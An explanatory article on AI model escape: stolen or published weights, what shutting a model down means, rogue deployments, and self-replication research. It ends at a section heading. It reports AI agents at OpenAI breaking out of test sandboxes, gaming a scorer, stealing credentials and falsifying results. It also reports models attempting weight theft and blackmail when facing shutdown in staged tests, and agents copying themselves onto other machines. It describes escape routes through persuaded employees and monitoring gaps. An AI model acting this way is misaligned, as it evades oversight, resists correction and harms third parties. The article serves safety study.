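# AI escape through human accomplices or stolen weights, and whether open release makes a model harder to shut down

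## Model weights, running copies and the meanings of "switching off"

In AI safety, "escape" means that an AI model gets out of its developer's control and can run on computers the developer has no say over. The model might copy itself out, or a person might help it or steal it. Some developers choose to publish their models for anyone to download, which also puts copies beyond their reach. People worry about these cases largely because the usual remedy for a misbehaving program is to turn it off. This is simple enough for software in one company's data centre. When a model runs in many places, on machines with different owners, it is much less clear what "off" would mean, and the answer depends on basic facts about files and hardware.

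### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. They set how strongly each part of the model's network reacts to signals from other parts, and together they determine what the model produces for a given input. In training, the developer starts with random weights, runs vast amounts of text through the network and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights to improve the output. In inference, which comes after training, a computer loads the finished weights and uses them to calculate answers or actions, ordinarily without changing them.

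Training a model takes far more computing power than running a single copy. The French company Mistral trained its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 model on 4,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) for roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese model nearly three times that size, runs on a single server with eight GPUs. Anyone who obtains a model's finished weights needs only the hardware to run it, not the hardware to train it.

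Weights are digital, so a copy matches the original bit for bit, and copying leaves the original in place. A developer whose weights have been stolen therefore still has its model and may not notice the theft. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that there is "no undo button" for published weights, since people can keep downloading and redistributing the file indefinitely.

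One weights file can supply any number of running copies. Each copy is a server, or a group of servers, that has loaded the weights into memory. The file holds what the model learned in training, but not the conversations or unfinished tasks of any running copy, which operators store elsewhere.

### What it takes to run a copy

Weights on a disk do nothing. To act, the model needs a computer with enough fast memory to hold them, and a rough estimate takes one multiplication:

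memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is among the largest models anyone can download. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a 4-bit format for the weights. Four bits are half a byte, so the weights should take up about 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. In the older 16-bit format, they would need 5.6 terabytes.

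The real file is a little bigger than the estimate. Hyperstack, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, measured its download at 1,560.94 gigabytes. The configuration details in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* show that Moonshot left some parts of the network, including the attention layers and the image encoder, out of the 4-bit compression, which explains most of the difference. Inference also needs working space on top of the weights. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, put that at around 20% extra, which would bring K3 to just under 1.9 terabytes. Long conversations or many simultaneous users increase the figure.

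K3's design does little to reduce this memory requirement. K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which means it processes each token (a word or piece of a word) with only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and so uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. This reduces the arithmetic, but the next token may need different experts, so a server has to keep all of them in memory to answer at normal speed.

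A two-terabyte portable drive can hold K3, but running it takes much larger hardware. The DGX B300, a data-centre server from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes in all (NVIDIA's product page gives 2.1). It weighs up to 168 kilograms and draws 14.5 kilowatts, several times what a household socket can supply. Even so, K3 "can barely fit" in one, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models. With the B200, an earlier GPU from the same family, K3 needs at least 16 chips. With the older H100, it needs four servers of eight GPUs each, according to *Kimi K3*, from the documentation for the rival program SGLang. Solaiman and colleagues priced an H100 at about $25,000 in early 2025. At that price, 32 of them would cost $800,000, not including the rest of the servers.

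The chips can also be rented. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 rented H100s at $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. That price could stop a hobbyist but would hardly stop a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group. Serving the public takes more hardware, and Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for that purpose. Smaller models need much less. Solaiman and colleagues point to a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer. Hardware is therefore an obstacle mainly for the largest models, which are the ones whose escape people worry about most. A copy of such a model needs a machine that someone owns and supplies with electricity, and if the machine is rented, the owner might ask what it is being used for.

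### The agent's computer and the model's computer

Many current systems are agents, in which a model works through a long task by running commands, editing files and browsing the web. The model usually runs on a different computer from the one where it does this work.

A typical agent has at least three parts: the model weights, which sit on inference servers; a controlling program called the harness; and a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where code can run without touching anything important. The harness sends the model a description of the task and receives text in return. When that text includes a command, the harness passes it to the sandbox and sends the result back to the model. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one version of this design in its subtitle as "decoupling the brain from the hands".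 Another Anthropic post, *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, says that in the company's service for running agents, the harness that calls Claude runs separately from the sandbox, and a log of every model call and tool result connects the two. Anthropic contrasts this with an arrangement in which the agent and its code shared one container. There, the code ran beside the user's credentials, and the whole run was lost if the container failed.

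An agent that breaks out of its sandbox has reached other computers, which may be serious in itself, but the breakout alone does not give it access to its own weights. Those are on different machines, and for a model of K3's size they take up a terabyte and a half. Because of this separation, destroying the sandbox removes the agent's working environment but leaves the model running. If the inference provider stops answering calls, however, every agent that depends on it stops making decisions, wherever the agent's code is.

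Someone who has the weights and a large enough server can run the model, the harness and the sandbox on the same machine. No outside provider could then stop the agent by refusing service.

### Closed, hosted and open-weight models

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer or licensed partners control. Users send it requests over the internet, through an app or an API (a connection that lets other programs use the model), but never receive the weights, so they cannot run the model themselves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models work this way, and customers can often reach them through a large cloud company as well.

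An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, typically from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Such models are often called "open-source", which is slightly misleading. Özcan and colleagues explain that open source traditionally includes everything needed to inspect and rebuild a piece of work, whereas many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. A user can run and alter the model but could not reproduce it from scratch, though the weights are what matter for questions of control.

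A model is "hosted" when someone other than the user operates the computer it runs on. Closed models are always hosted from the user's point of view, and open-weight models can be too. Most people who use a very large open-weight model will probably use a hosted copy, since few own the hardware to run it. DeepSeek offers its V4 model both as an online service under the company's terms, which requires no hardware from the user, and as weights under the MIT License, a permissive software licence. Other firms can host a published model without its developer's involvement. NVIDIA, for example, offers K3 as a trial service under its own terms, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model.

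Whoever operates the computer also decides which safeguards apply. Anthropic's two most capable models of June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, shared the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had stronger safeguards for general release, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and block dangerous ones. Classifiers of this kind are separate from the model's weights, so a copy of the weights would not include them. Training can also teach a model to refuse requests, and a copy of the weights keeps the effects of that training, but Özcan and colleagues note that people who have the weights can undo them cheaply by training the model a little further. Solaiman and colleagues add that copies on private hardware are hard or impossible to monitor.

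### Four things people call "shutting down"

"Switching off" a model can mean at least four different things. A developer can cut off users, by closing accounts or refusing requests, while the model keeps running for its own staff. It can also stop inference at one provider, so that no server there runs the model for anyone. Both are forms of provider shutdown. A full shutdown stops every running copy, wherever it is. Finally, someone can delete the weights.

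Deletion and full shutdown can each happen without the other. A server that has already loaded the weights can keep running after someone erases the file on disk. If every server stops but the file survives, the model can be back very soon. Hyperstack's copy of K3 was answering requests eleven minutes after the company started the software. Deletion is final only if it covers every stored copy, including backups. Even then, a developer that kept its data and code could train a similar model for roughly the original cost.

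Fable 5 and K3 show what a developer can do in the closed and the open-weight case.

| Act | Anthropic, with Fable 5 (closed) | Moonshot, with K3 (weights public) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off users | Yes | Only users of its own service |
| Stop inference at one provider | Yes | Only on its own servers |
| Stop every running copy | Yes, with its cloud partners, if no weights have leaked | No |
| Delete the weights | Yes, on the same condition | Only its own copies |

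Anthropic had to use the first of these powers three days after launch. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models available. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reports. Anthropic had to re-enable access separately on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, the cloud services that resell its models.

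Fable 5 came back as the same model with a new classifier, so Anthropic must have kept the weights. It probably never stopped inference entirely. During the suspension, the company trained the classifier to block the technique that had alarmed the government, and found that it worked in over 99% of cases. Government researchers also tested the old and new safeguards, which would be hard to do without running the model. On this evidence, the suspension cut off public access to Fable 5 but did not shut the model down.

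Moonshot launched K3 as an online service in mid-July and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, K3 was in effect a closed model, and Moonshot could have carried out any of the four acts. It used a mild form of the first when it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had outrun its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once the weights were out, such a decision affected only Moonshot's own service. Hyperstack had its copy running on 28 July, on a type of GPU that the official instructions did not list.

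Moonshot could close its service, delete its own files and remove the model from Hugging Face, but this would neither stop the model running on servers at NVIDIA or Hyperstack nor delete copies other people had downloaded. The licence gives Moonshot some legal control over other users, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms are easy to enforce. They cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly forbade.

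Mistral deliberately left itself a similar interval. It opened Large 4 to the public as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing the weights. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face by 29 October. Until they were published, Mistral could still have withdrawn the model completely in response to a bad test result.

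## What counts as an escape, and who does the copying

Moonshot and Mistral deliberately gave up control of their models. Safety researchers worry more about cases where the developer did not choose to do so, and these cases differ considerably. People also use "escape" for an agent that gets out of a test environment without taking its weights with it.

### Leike's test of control and Shlegeris's rogue deployments

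Jan Leike (2023), then at OpenAI, asked in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* whether a model could "steal" its own weights and copy them to a server that its owner does not control. He considered a developer in control of a model if it can take the model down, restrict access to it, move it to another server or delete it. As a rule of thumb, he suggested checking whether the model runs on the developer's own servers. If it runs on someone else's, the developer can only contact the operator, who may be slow to answer or may refuse to help.

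Leike listed at least three ways a model could escape. It could persuade an employee to copy its weights, trick an employee into copying them, or exploit security flaws in the computers that run it. Only the last requires no human help. He wanted developers to test whether their models could persuade their engineers, and he noted that escape may get easier as more employees gain direct access to the weights.

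Leike also distinguished a model's ability to escape from its willingness to try. A model that can escape may not be inclined to, but its developer then has to show that it won't try. A person inside or outside the company could also instruct the model to copy itself. Leike did not expect most escaped models to become more powerful, because they would lack the chips and skill to train better versions of themselves. He thought one might just earn enough to pay its own cloud bills, perhaps through crime.

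A year later, Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, used a different criterion. Shlegeris defined a rogue deployment as one "where the safety measures are absent", meaning the monitoring, security controls and other precautions that a developer applies to every use of a model. This definition covers a stolen model in a thief's data centre and a model that has copied itself to an outside server, but also an unmonitored copy inside the developer's own data centre.

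Leike's and Shlegeris's criteria classify the internal copy differently. The developer still controls it under Leike's rule of thumb, because it runs on the developer's servers, but it is already rogue under Shlegeris's definition. Leike's fuller test gives a less certain answer, since the developer could take the copy down but would have to find it first.

Shlegeris thought people underrated this internal case. The model might start such a copy itself while doing research for the company. An employee might do it for personal gain, or senior managers might do it in a power struggle. Hackers who broke in but could not get the weights out might run the model on the company's computers and use it remotely. He suspected that internal copies are harder to prevent than exfiltration, since a limit on uploads might catch a file as large as the weights. They are easier to end, because the developer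 knows where the data centre is and can shut all of it down. In a later comment, he still considered internal copies probably more important than self-exfiltration when companies use possibly misaligned agents for their own work. Some companies now let outsiders test for this weakness. Wiblin (2026) describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing an evil Claude that wanted to launch a rogue deployment.

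He cares about rogue deployments of any kind because causing a catastrophe takes a great deal of work, at least for an AI that is not vastly cleverer than people, and every step gives the developer's monitors another chance to notice. Starting an unmonitored copy takes very little work if the model already has access to its weights, and the AI can then do the long, suspicious part unobserved.

### Five cases and open release

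Neither definition records who did the copying or who wanted it, and both matter for deciding how to prevent it.

| Case | Who acts | Who wants it | Who controls the copy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a test environment | The agent | The agent, usually as a means to finish a task | There is no new copy, and the developer still runs the model |
| Rogue deployment on the developer's servers | The model, an employee or an intruder | Whoever starts it | Whoever starts it, until the developer finds it |
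| Self-exfiltration | The model | The model, or a person who instructed it | The model, unless the owner of the outside server steps in |
| Assisted exfiltration | A person, knowingly or not | The model, and sometimes the person too | The person at first, and perhaps the model later |
| Theft | Employees, criminals or states | The thief | The thief |
| Open release | The developer | The developer | Everyone who downloads the weights, each for their own copy |

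Leike would call it self-exfiltration if a model persuaded an employee to copy it. A separate name for this case, assisted exfiltration, is useful because it requires different defences. Fixing every flaw in a company's servers would not stop an engineer who has permission to use the weights and decides to take them.

Assisted exfiltration and theft can leave identical security records. Two employees might copy the same file, one because the model convinced her that it deserved to be free and the other because he had a buyer. To tell the cases apart, investigators would need the employees' conversations with the model, and even those might not show whether the employee or the model first had the idea.

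Leike wrote that open models "are already exfiltrated with their release". This is right about the result, but unlike a developer whose weights are stolen, one that publishes them has authorised the copying and can choose the date, so it can test the model first, as Mistral did.

### Cases that fit badly

Suppose an intelligence service steals a model and the model does whatever the service asks. The developer has lost control by Leike's test, and the copy is a rogue deployment by Shlegeris's. But people still control the copy. The service can switch it off and has good reason to guard it, if only against other thieves. A developer losing control of a model is therefore different from humans losing control of it, and a warning about one should not pass for a warning about the other.

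The service might then lose control of its copy. Shlegeris expects thieves to retrain a stolen model to remove its safety training, and they may also watch it less closely than its developer did. If the model starts running copies that the thieves don't know about, they have a rogue deployment on their own servers. Leike noted that criminals could also steal a model that had already escaped by itself. Knowing whether a copy left by theft or self-exfiltration is therefore not enough to tell who controls it later.

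An AI that fails to prevent a theft is harder to classify. Developers already use models to monitor other models, and they could also use one to guard the weights. If it overlooks a thief through poor judgement, the event is simply theft. If it recognises the thief and stays silent because it wants a copy to get out, it has contributed to the theft but did not cause it. "Assisted exfiltration" seems too strong a term unless the AI had both the duty and the means to stop the copying. The classification would depend largely on what the AI knew and why it stayed silent, which investigators could only infer from its records.

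Finally, a model might persuade its developer to publish the weights. Formally, this is an ordinary open release, authorised by the people entitled to decide, so no security system would raise an alarm. But if the model argued for publication in order to get beyond the developer's reach, the outcome is the one assisted exfiltration aims at, with the whole company as the accomplice. The fair test is probably whether the model was honest. A developer that hears sound arguments, knowing the model may have a stake in the answer, has taken advice, but one that the model has deceived about the risks has not really made the choice itself.

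### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of their test environments and broke into the model library Hugging Face. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests frontier models for dangers, told his staff to remember it as the "first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and so did one of the outside investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

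The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out with help from Redwood Research.

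OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Many of the exercises appear to have no solution, which made persistence a liability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident.

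OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the agents could use an internal service for installing software packages. In May, during training, agents began to leave notes for each other on this service, and some reached the internet through it. An OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May, but the managers who handled security incidents did not understand what was happening. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing the service. The on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents took the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

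Within two days the agents were back online and had a new message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without solving it. They believed that the scoring program would also read the record of their work and reject a flag if they hadn't solved the exercise. So hundreds of them tried to find out how the scoring worked so they could fool it, and some thought they might find clues on Hugging Face.

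In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in as an attempt to obtain test solutions. METR reviewed about 1,300 agent transcripts, relying heavily on AI to read them, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The effort was pointless either way, because OpenAI's version of the test never made the check that the agents feared, and they would have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

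On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and eventually about 700 took part. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also took over a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal and stored material in another person's account at a firm OpenAI does not name.

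Most of the agents knew that this went beyond their task. METR found that, of 533 agents on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that paused over whether it had permission. Another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

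People had only a small part in this. Agents asked for access to private datasets, and METR reports that a few of the requests succeeded. Any dataset owner who approved a request helped the agents without knowing it. One agent suggested sending a dataset's owner a polite email but asked the others whether this would be social engineering, and another told it not to send the email.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own tests. Agents were also attacking OpenAI, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported its test machines. That activity set off an alert, and the next day OpenAI staff matched the evidence to Hugging Face's announcement. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model and had picked up keys that earlier agents had left behind.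 Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later published its own 23-page account.

In the table's terms, the agents left a test environment and then broke into other organisations' computers. Their commands and scripts ran at Hugging Face and Modal, but as far as anyone has disclosed, the models kept running on OpenAI's servers. Whether this was also a rogue deployment is debatable. OpenAI launched the agents itself, so nobody had started a secret copy. But the monitors OpenAI used for much of its other internal work did not cover these tests, and Shlegeris's examples of rogue internal deployment include an employee who skips safety steps out of laziness or incompetence. His definition assumes precautions that apply to every use of a model, and OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every use in July. The company has since extended it to all training and evaluation in which models of Sol's ability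 or above use tools. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Whether any weights left

After the incident, some AI safety writers demanded that OpenAI prove no copy of its model was running on someone else's computer. They argued that because OpenAI had taken days to notice the agents' break-out, the absence of any report of copied weights was weak evidence that none had been copied. They wanted developers to provide this proof after every break-out, however unlikely a copy seemed, because other safety-critical industries have to demonstrate safety rather than assume it.

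Others replied that a break-out of this kind brings an agent little closer to its weights, which sit on separate inference servers. AI companies limit how much data can leave those servers and have strong commercial reasons to protect their contents. On this view, the attack on Hugging Face hardly changes the odds that any weights leaked.

The reply is convincing for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were trying to get a passing score and a copy of the weights would not have helped. The size of the weights is another obstacle. One of the larger files that OpenAI mentions agents taking was 731 megabytes, and the weights of Kimi K3 are about two thousand times bigger. OpenAI has not published the size of its research model, but a transfer anywhere near the size of Kimi K3's weights should be visible in network records.

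The attack on OpenAI's own systems is harder to judge. Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and obtained access tokens for a service that stores secrets. OpenAI later moved the research model's checkpoints (saved versions of its weights) to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. Weights had evidently been stored in the research environment, and the argument about separate inference servers does not apply to those copies. OpenAI did not say in its August summary whether the agents could have reached them.

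OpenAI has disclosed more about what it did with the weights once it knew. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference with the model and its derivatives. On 28 July, it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that it had missed. A developer that can overlook a version of its model on its own computers will find it much harder to show that no version exists anywhere else.

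OpenAI did not say in its July statement or its August summary whether it had looked for copies outside the company, and nobody has disclosed any sign of one. METR could not settle the matter because the terms of its investigation excluded the extent of the security breach and the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI did hire the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its account of what the models did on its network. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post about METR's report, objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after accidents.

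Even full access might not produce certainty. METR found that agents had falsified results in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Every case it found was a small test. It saw no agent succeed in deleting its records afterwards, but could not rule out that one had. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the records its monitors and graders rely on.

A search for copied weights could also miss an agent that had set itself up elsewhere without them. The agent's harness is an ordinary program and far easier to move than the weights. A harness running on an outside computer with stolen credentials could keep sending requests to the developer's model until the developer cancelled the credentials.

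## How far models get without human help

The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed almost no help from people. If a model could copy out its own weights with as little help, developers would have little reason to worry about accomplices. Whether it would escape depends on its willingness to try and its ability to succeed, the two things Leike distinguished. Researchers test these separately, and a model can show much more of one than the other.

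### What models do when escape seems possible

Researchers usually test whether a model is inclined to copy itself by inventing a scenario in which it seems able to copy its weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites two of the best-known early results, both from 2024. In one, some models tried to copy their weights to an outside server when they learned that they would be replaced. In the other, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after testers had trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% of control trials.

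Anthropic saw similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The system card for the Claude 4 models, a safety report published with them, has one section on whether the model continues an escape attempt already under way and another on self-exfiltration "under extreme circumstances". Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 generally prefers to preserve itself by ethical means but, when it has none, sometimes tries to steal its weights or blackmails people it believes are trying to shut it down (Fortune, 2025). Another passage describes such actions in the finished model as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models (quoted in Gruber, 2025). Opus 4 nearly always described openly what it was doing, and Anthropic did not think the behaviour reflected a tendency present in ordinary use.

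These tests are contrived. In the blackmail test, according to Fortune, Opus 4 had only two real options, to accept replacement or threaten to expose an engineer's affair, and the testers had prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. METR gave little weight to such staged demonstrations when it assessed four AI companies in 2026. A figure of 80% from a test built to provoke an escape doesn't measure how often escapes would happen in normal work. But the tests do show that some models will try to escape under some conditions, and a developer whose model handles millions of conversations can't be sure that none of them will produce those conditions by accident.

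Two research teams tried to test agents under conditions closer to normal work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent managed a service on a server cluster, with instructions that never mentioned replication. The experiment tested whether heavy load or scarce resources would lead the agent to copy itself anyway. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) covers similar tests of more than 20 agents, and Air and colleagues report that over half of the models attempted replication under such pressure. Starting extra copies is a sensible response to an overloaded service, so this is weak evidence that the agents were trying to escape. It does show how an agent could end up running copies nobody asked for.

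The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves outside tests designed to bring out this behaviour.

Anthropic was more cautious in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that it did not release widely. The company saw no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but found that the model occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get past a technical obstacle. The model usually did this openly, but in fewer than one in 500,000 outputs it was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice. Anthropic thought it possible, though unlikely, that the model would set up a rogue deployment just to get around a limit on its permissions. The company had "moderate confidence", less than it had for earlier models, that Mythos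 Preview would not attempt self-exfiltration or any of the five other harmful courses of action in the report.

### The Fudan experiments

The claim that AI can already replicate without help became widely known in December 2024, when four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They gave two open-weight models a command line and told each to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device. A trial counted as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B in five of ten. Neither model refused in any trial. Some of the failures were rather basic. In one, the system ended its own run by shutting down its model server over a suspected conflict with another program.

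The Fudan team's result seemed to contradict OpenAI and Google, which had tested stronger models on similar skills and reported a low risk. Differences between the tests partly explain this. The Fudan team used open-weight models because the files were already there to copy.

Critics thought the task far too easy to justify talk of a red line. In a forum comment a few days after the announcement, Will Howard (2024) pointed out that the models had ready-made scripts to run and that ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. He argued that viruses do not threaten humanity because they can neither get around serious attempts to patch the systems they exploit nor gain new abilities as they spread, and he saw no significant advance in either. Others compared the task to copying a working program into another folder on the same computer. An escaped model would have to find hardware,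 pay for it or break into it, and avoid detection.

Three months later, the same group published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which tested 32 models; 11 of them replicated. Success rates rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The study also reported cases in which a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. These cases are more worrying than the number of models that replicated, but the researchers had built the scenario for the purpose, and the system again copied itself to a device it had access to. The critics' main objection therefore still applied. The Fudan work shows that models can do the technical work of installing themselves, which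 is routine for many human engineers, but it doesn't show whether they could get onto a machine where nobody wants them.

### RepliBench and the stages that stayed hard

The UK AI Security Institute approached the question by listing what an AI would need to do to replicate in the real world and testing each part. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from 2025, consists of 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks, in four groups:

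- obtaining the model's weights from a protected environment
- obtaining money or computing power
- installing a working copy on new machines
- keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control

The institute tested seven leading models in sandboxes, with simulated banks and cloud companies where possible. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations and on the hardest versions of 9.

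Those scores use a generous measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that succeeds in just under 7% of attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Ten attempts may be realistic when failure has no consequences, as when an agent is filling in a form on a cloud company's website, but much less so when a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

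Models did best at tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a server of the right size or sending a cryptocurrency payment. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running. They failed completely at the identity checks that banks use, which an accomplice with a passport and a bank account could quickly get past. The institute concluded that models would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system "without human enablers".

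Scores have risen quickly. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 scored below 5% and two models of summer 2025 scored above 60%, according to the Frontier AI Trends Report. Obtaining money and computing power remained the easiest part, and installing and maintaining copies remained the hardest. The institute still thought replication was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because an AI would have to complete several of these steps in a row without being detected. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only about 13% of the time, even if nobody was looking for it.

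RepliBench is better at ruling out replication than at proving it possible. If a model fails at a necessary step, it probably cannot replicate, but a model that passes every simplified step might still fail at the real thing. But a low score can reflect reluctance as well as inability, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, while others skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical or reported work they had not done.

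### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps together. From a single prompt, their agents had to break into another machine, install a model there and get the copy to answer requests. Open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B instead, because their own weights were on their developers' servers.

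| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
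| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Most of Claude's improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 transferred the weights every time it got in. In 2025, the UK institute found that installing a copy on a new machine was one of the hardest stages, but it no longer seems to be much of an obstacle when the machine is undefended. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the figures in the table are probably too low for current ones.

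The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. In the larger series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell to 9% for copies of copies and 6% for the next generation. At 9% per attempt, a copy would need about eleven suitable targets on average to produce one successor.

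Suitable targets are scarce. Air and colleagues built their own target machines, each with a single easy flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have. They told the agent where to find the machines and equipped them with the expensive GPUs that a copy needs. They consider finding such machines on the real internet the most likely bottleneck, but did not test it. Outside experts made similar points in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the system "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, did not think a model as large as Mythos could feasibly replicate yet. He worried more about criminals using such agents to speed up familiar attacks.

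File size supports Watkins's view. The Qwen3.5-122B weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and the Kimi K3 weights take up thirteen times as much. An AI could spread by running a smaller model, but then the weaker model would be the one that escaped. The study is therefore much better evidence about small open-weight models than about the closed models whose escape causes the most concern. An open-weight model's weights are very easy to obtain. In some runs, the agent identified the model as publicly available and downloaded a fresh copy from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it.

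As these scores rose, developers gave them less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

### Rogue deployments at four AI companies

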